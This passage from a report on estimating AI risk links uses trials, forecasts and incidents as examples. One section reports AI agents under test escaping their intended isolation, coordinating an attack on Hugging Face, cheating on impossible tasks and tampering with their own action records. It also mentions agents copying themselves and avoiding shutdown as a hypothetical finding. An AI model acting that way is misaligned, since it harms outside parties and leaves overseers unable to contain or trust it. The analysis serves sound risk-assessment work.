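But the result covers only part of the pathway. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. They were also new to using AI for this work, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models will improve and people will get better at using them. An analyst who applies the 1.42 to a 2026 model should widen the range and explain why.

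This trial also provides a rare test of how well experts predict the strength of an AI risk link. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected before anyone knew the results, though after the trial had begun. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

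| Median forecast or result | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The forecasts were too high for both groups. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the results surprised many experts who had predicted a larger effect. How wrong the forecasts were depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to 7 percentage points, which excludes the panel's 15 points. The interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the panel's 2.3.

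Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, while warning that the groups were small. That ranking holds for the success rates, but the virologists' ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The virologists may have badly misjudged how hard the tasks were for novices and still had a reasonable idea of how much AI would help. Each ratio is one median divided by another, so it may not match what a typical virologist believed. A forecasting exercise that asked directly for the gain from AI, with a range, could score the judgement that a risk model needs.

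### From the measured step to the final harm

The trial measured success in the laboratory, so someone still has to judge how success there affects the chance of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the same 77 people again after they learned the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

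The experts gave estimates for hypothetical future trials. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimate roughly doubled when the success rate rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%.

One simple explanation is that only part of the risk depends on novices. Suppose a share s of the risk rises in proportion to their success rate and the rest stays the same. If success becomes k times as likely, the new risk is:

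0.3% × [(1 − s) + s × k]

With k = 5, a risk of 0.7% implies that s is about one third. With k = 10, the same share gives a risk of 1.2%, close to the panel's 1.3%. The rest of the risk could come from trained scientists and from laboratory accidents, which the question included. An analyst can use a few conditional forecasts in this way to find out what experts assume about the rest of a pathway, though this doesn't show that the panel was right.

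The forecasts also varied much less in the second survey. The trial could have made experts more precise about the link, but they had also seen each other's forecasts by then, which could have brought the forecasts closer together even without new evidence.

### Comparison classes and many-step arguments

When there is no experiment, experts often look for a comparison class, a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate. The share of those cases that showed an effect suggests how likely the new link is to exist, the average effect suggests how strong it is, and the spread of effects suggests how precisely anyone can predict that strength.

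An expert's estimate for a link that has never been observed depends on which class of past cases they compare it with. In an invented example, one expert compares AI assistance with earlier automated hacking tools, which added 5 to 15 percentage points to attackers' success rate. Another compares it with adding a skilled person to the team, which added 30 to 50 points. Each may give a narrow range and be quite sure of it, because the cases within each class agree. Most of the uncertainty is about which comparison applies. If both seem equally plausible, the average gain is 25 points, which neither class makes likely. An organiser could ask each expert to name two classes and say how much weight each deserves, instead of asking only for a range.

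In a 2023 project, the choice of comparison was part of a much larger disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it worked together for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. Over the project, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

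The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They could also summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

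They differed, too, in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Questions about individual links can miss this kind of doubt. Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic both accept that each of five steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, which gives 17% for the pathway. Both would put the risk at 0.1% if the argument turned out to be no guide to the future. The concerned expert gives the argument a 90% chance of being a good guide, and the sceptic gives it 5%:

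Concerned: 0.90 × 17% + 0.10 × 0.1% ≈ 15%

Sceptic: 0.05 × 17% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.9%

The experts agree about every link but differ sixteenfold about the result, because they differ in their confidence in the structure of the whole model. An analyst has to ask about that confidence separately. Applying it to every link as well would count it several times.

Readers discussed this difference under the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested that concerned participants need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The institute wants to know whether people who trust such arguments forecast less accurately. The answer would help analysts decide how much weight to give a pathway with many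 steps.

The project also looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change participants' minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics were more open to demonstrations than to theory. A finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown would have influenced them, and years of progress without such a finding would have reassured the concerned group.

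### When nothing has happened yet

Absence of an event is also evidence. Suppose testers give an AI agent 100 chances to attack a computer outside its test environment, and it never does. If each run has the same chance p of an attack and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. If the bound is right, the test environment can't be raising the chance of an attack by more than about 3 percentage points, which limits the strength of the link. The clean runs are only weak evidence about whether the link exists, since a 1% chance of an attack would also produce 100 clean runs more than a third of the time. The bound is also higher than a best guess would be. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after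 100 clean runs would be about 1%.

A small upper bound on the chance of an attack can still allow many attacks across many runs. After 1,000 runs without an attack, the chance per run could be as high as 0.3%. If a company then ran 20,000 agents once each, it could expect up to 60 attacks.

For rare disasters, the bound is almost useless. Ten years without an AI-caused epidemic would exclude only annual chances above about 26%. Lowering the bound to 0.3%, the median forecast for human-caused epidemics of any kind, would take about 1,000 such years.

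The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new model may have abilities that the tested one lacked, so the old runs set no bound on its behaviour. Attackers can change their methods after failing. Testers may fail to notice an event, in which case the true count isn't zero. And if all the runs used similar tasks, 1,000 of them may be little more informative than a few, because they omit unusual tasks that could trigger an attack. An expert who relies on a clean record should therefore say which conditions it covers and how likely they are to continue.

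### What a first occurrence settles

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

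Until July, an expert could reasonably doubt that AI agents under test would attack an outside company without being asked to. An expert who had given the link a 10% chance of existing and one who had given it 90% should now both be close to 100%. In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators says she hadn't expected the attack and calls it a major warning.

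The strength of the link is much less clear, because the rate depends on what counts as one trial. The totals for agents and evaluations in this table are invented, except for the 1,200 and the 700:

| What counts as a trial | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent, if OpenAI launched 20,000 | 700 ÷ 20,000 | 3.5% |
| An agent, if OpenAI launched 80,000 | 700 ÷ 80,000 | 0.9% |
| An agent that communicated with the others | 700 ÷ 1,200 | 58% |
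| A whole evaluation, if developers had run 50 similar ones | 1 ÷ 50 | 2% |

The first three rows treat the agents as independent, but they shared information and coordinated their work. If the first few hadn't made contact, there might have been no attack. The last row avoids this problem, but with one event in 50 evaluations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%, roughly a 200-fold range.

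The incident also doesn't show what made an attack more likely. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Measuring the effect of impossible tasks would require comparable runs in which every task had a solution. Measuring the effects of the type of model and the weaknesses in its isolation would require comparison runs too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out what conditions lead to such incidents, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

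Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI tools that were often wrong. They note that their data missed a small part of the activity and that agents had tampered with parts of some records. These limits make the counts less precise but don't cast doubt on whether the attack happened.

After the incident, an expert should therefore raise their existence confidence sharply, but only for the link the incident demonstrated. The incident doesn't show that agents would attack during ordinary use, or that such an attack would lead to a catastrophe. SaferAI's cyberattack models start with human attackers, so they have no such link to update. The incident is a reason to add one, with a wide range for its strength.

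### Whether some links should have no number

Some experts refuse to give a probability. In the tipping-point study, scientists declined in 21% of their responses, and nine of the 52 gave no probabilities at all. Some explained that the event was too remote or that model results were inconclusive. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* notes that many climate experts also refuse to take part in Delphi surveys.

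Experts who decline to guess the strength of a link that has never been observed have a good argument. Once a guess is in a model, the computer multiplies it as if it were a measurement, and readers of the final figure can't tell which inputs were based on evidence. Experts can express their ignorance more honestly by giving a range from 0 to 1, or by assigning a large share to ignorance in the belief functions that Lohn recommends. But if an organiser insists on a best guess, someone who means "I have no idea" may answer 50%.

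The usual reply is that decisions go ahead anyway and then rest on unstated numbers. In climate economics, for example, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) observe in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* that economists often ignored the costs of tipping points because those costs were so uncertain. In a model that adds up damages, leaving a cost out has the same effect as setting it to zero, a value that hardly any expert would defend.

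Kriegler and colleagues make a similar comparison with an economists' assessment published in 2000, which gave a 1.2% chance of losing a quarter of the world's output at 2.5°C of warming and a 6.8% chance at 6°C. The panel's lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one major change were 16% and 56% for roughly similar warming. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody knows how much damage the changes would do. But the economists' low numbers had been influencing policy advice without the scrutiny that a panel's answers receive.

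The reply is weaker than it seems because a decision implies only a range of probabilities. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion loss. If the developer cares only about average losses, declining to buy it implies a belief that the chance of the loss is below 0.2%, but not any particular figure below that. An expert who would never choose between 1% and 20% may still be confident that the chance is above 0.2%, which is enough for the developer to justify buying the safeguard.

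An organiser can let experts decline to give a best guess of a link's strength, and instead ask them whether the link is strong enough to change the decision. If they can't answer that either, the analyst can run the model twice, with the link at its weakest and strongest plausible values. If the same option comes out best in both runs, nobody needs to estimate the link's strength. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to choose a value, or a rule for acting without one, and should record that choice as their own judgement, not the experts'.
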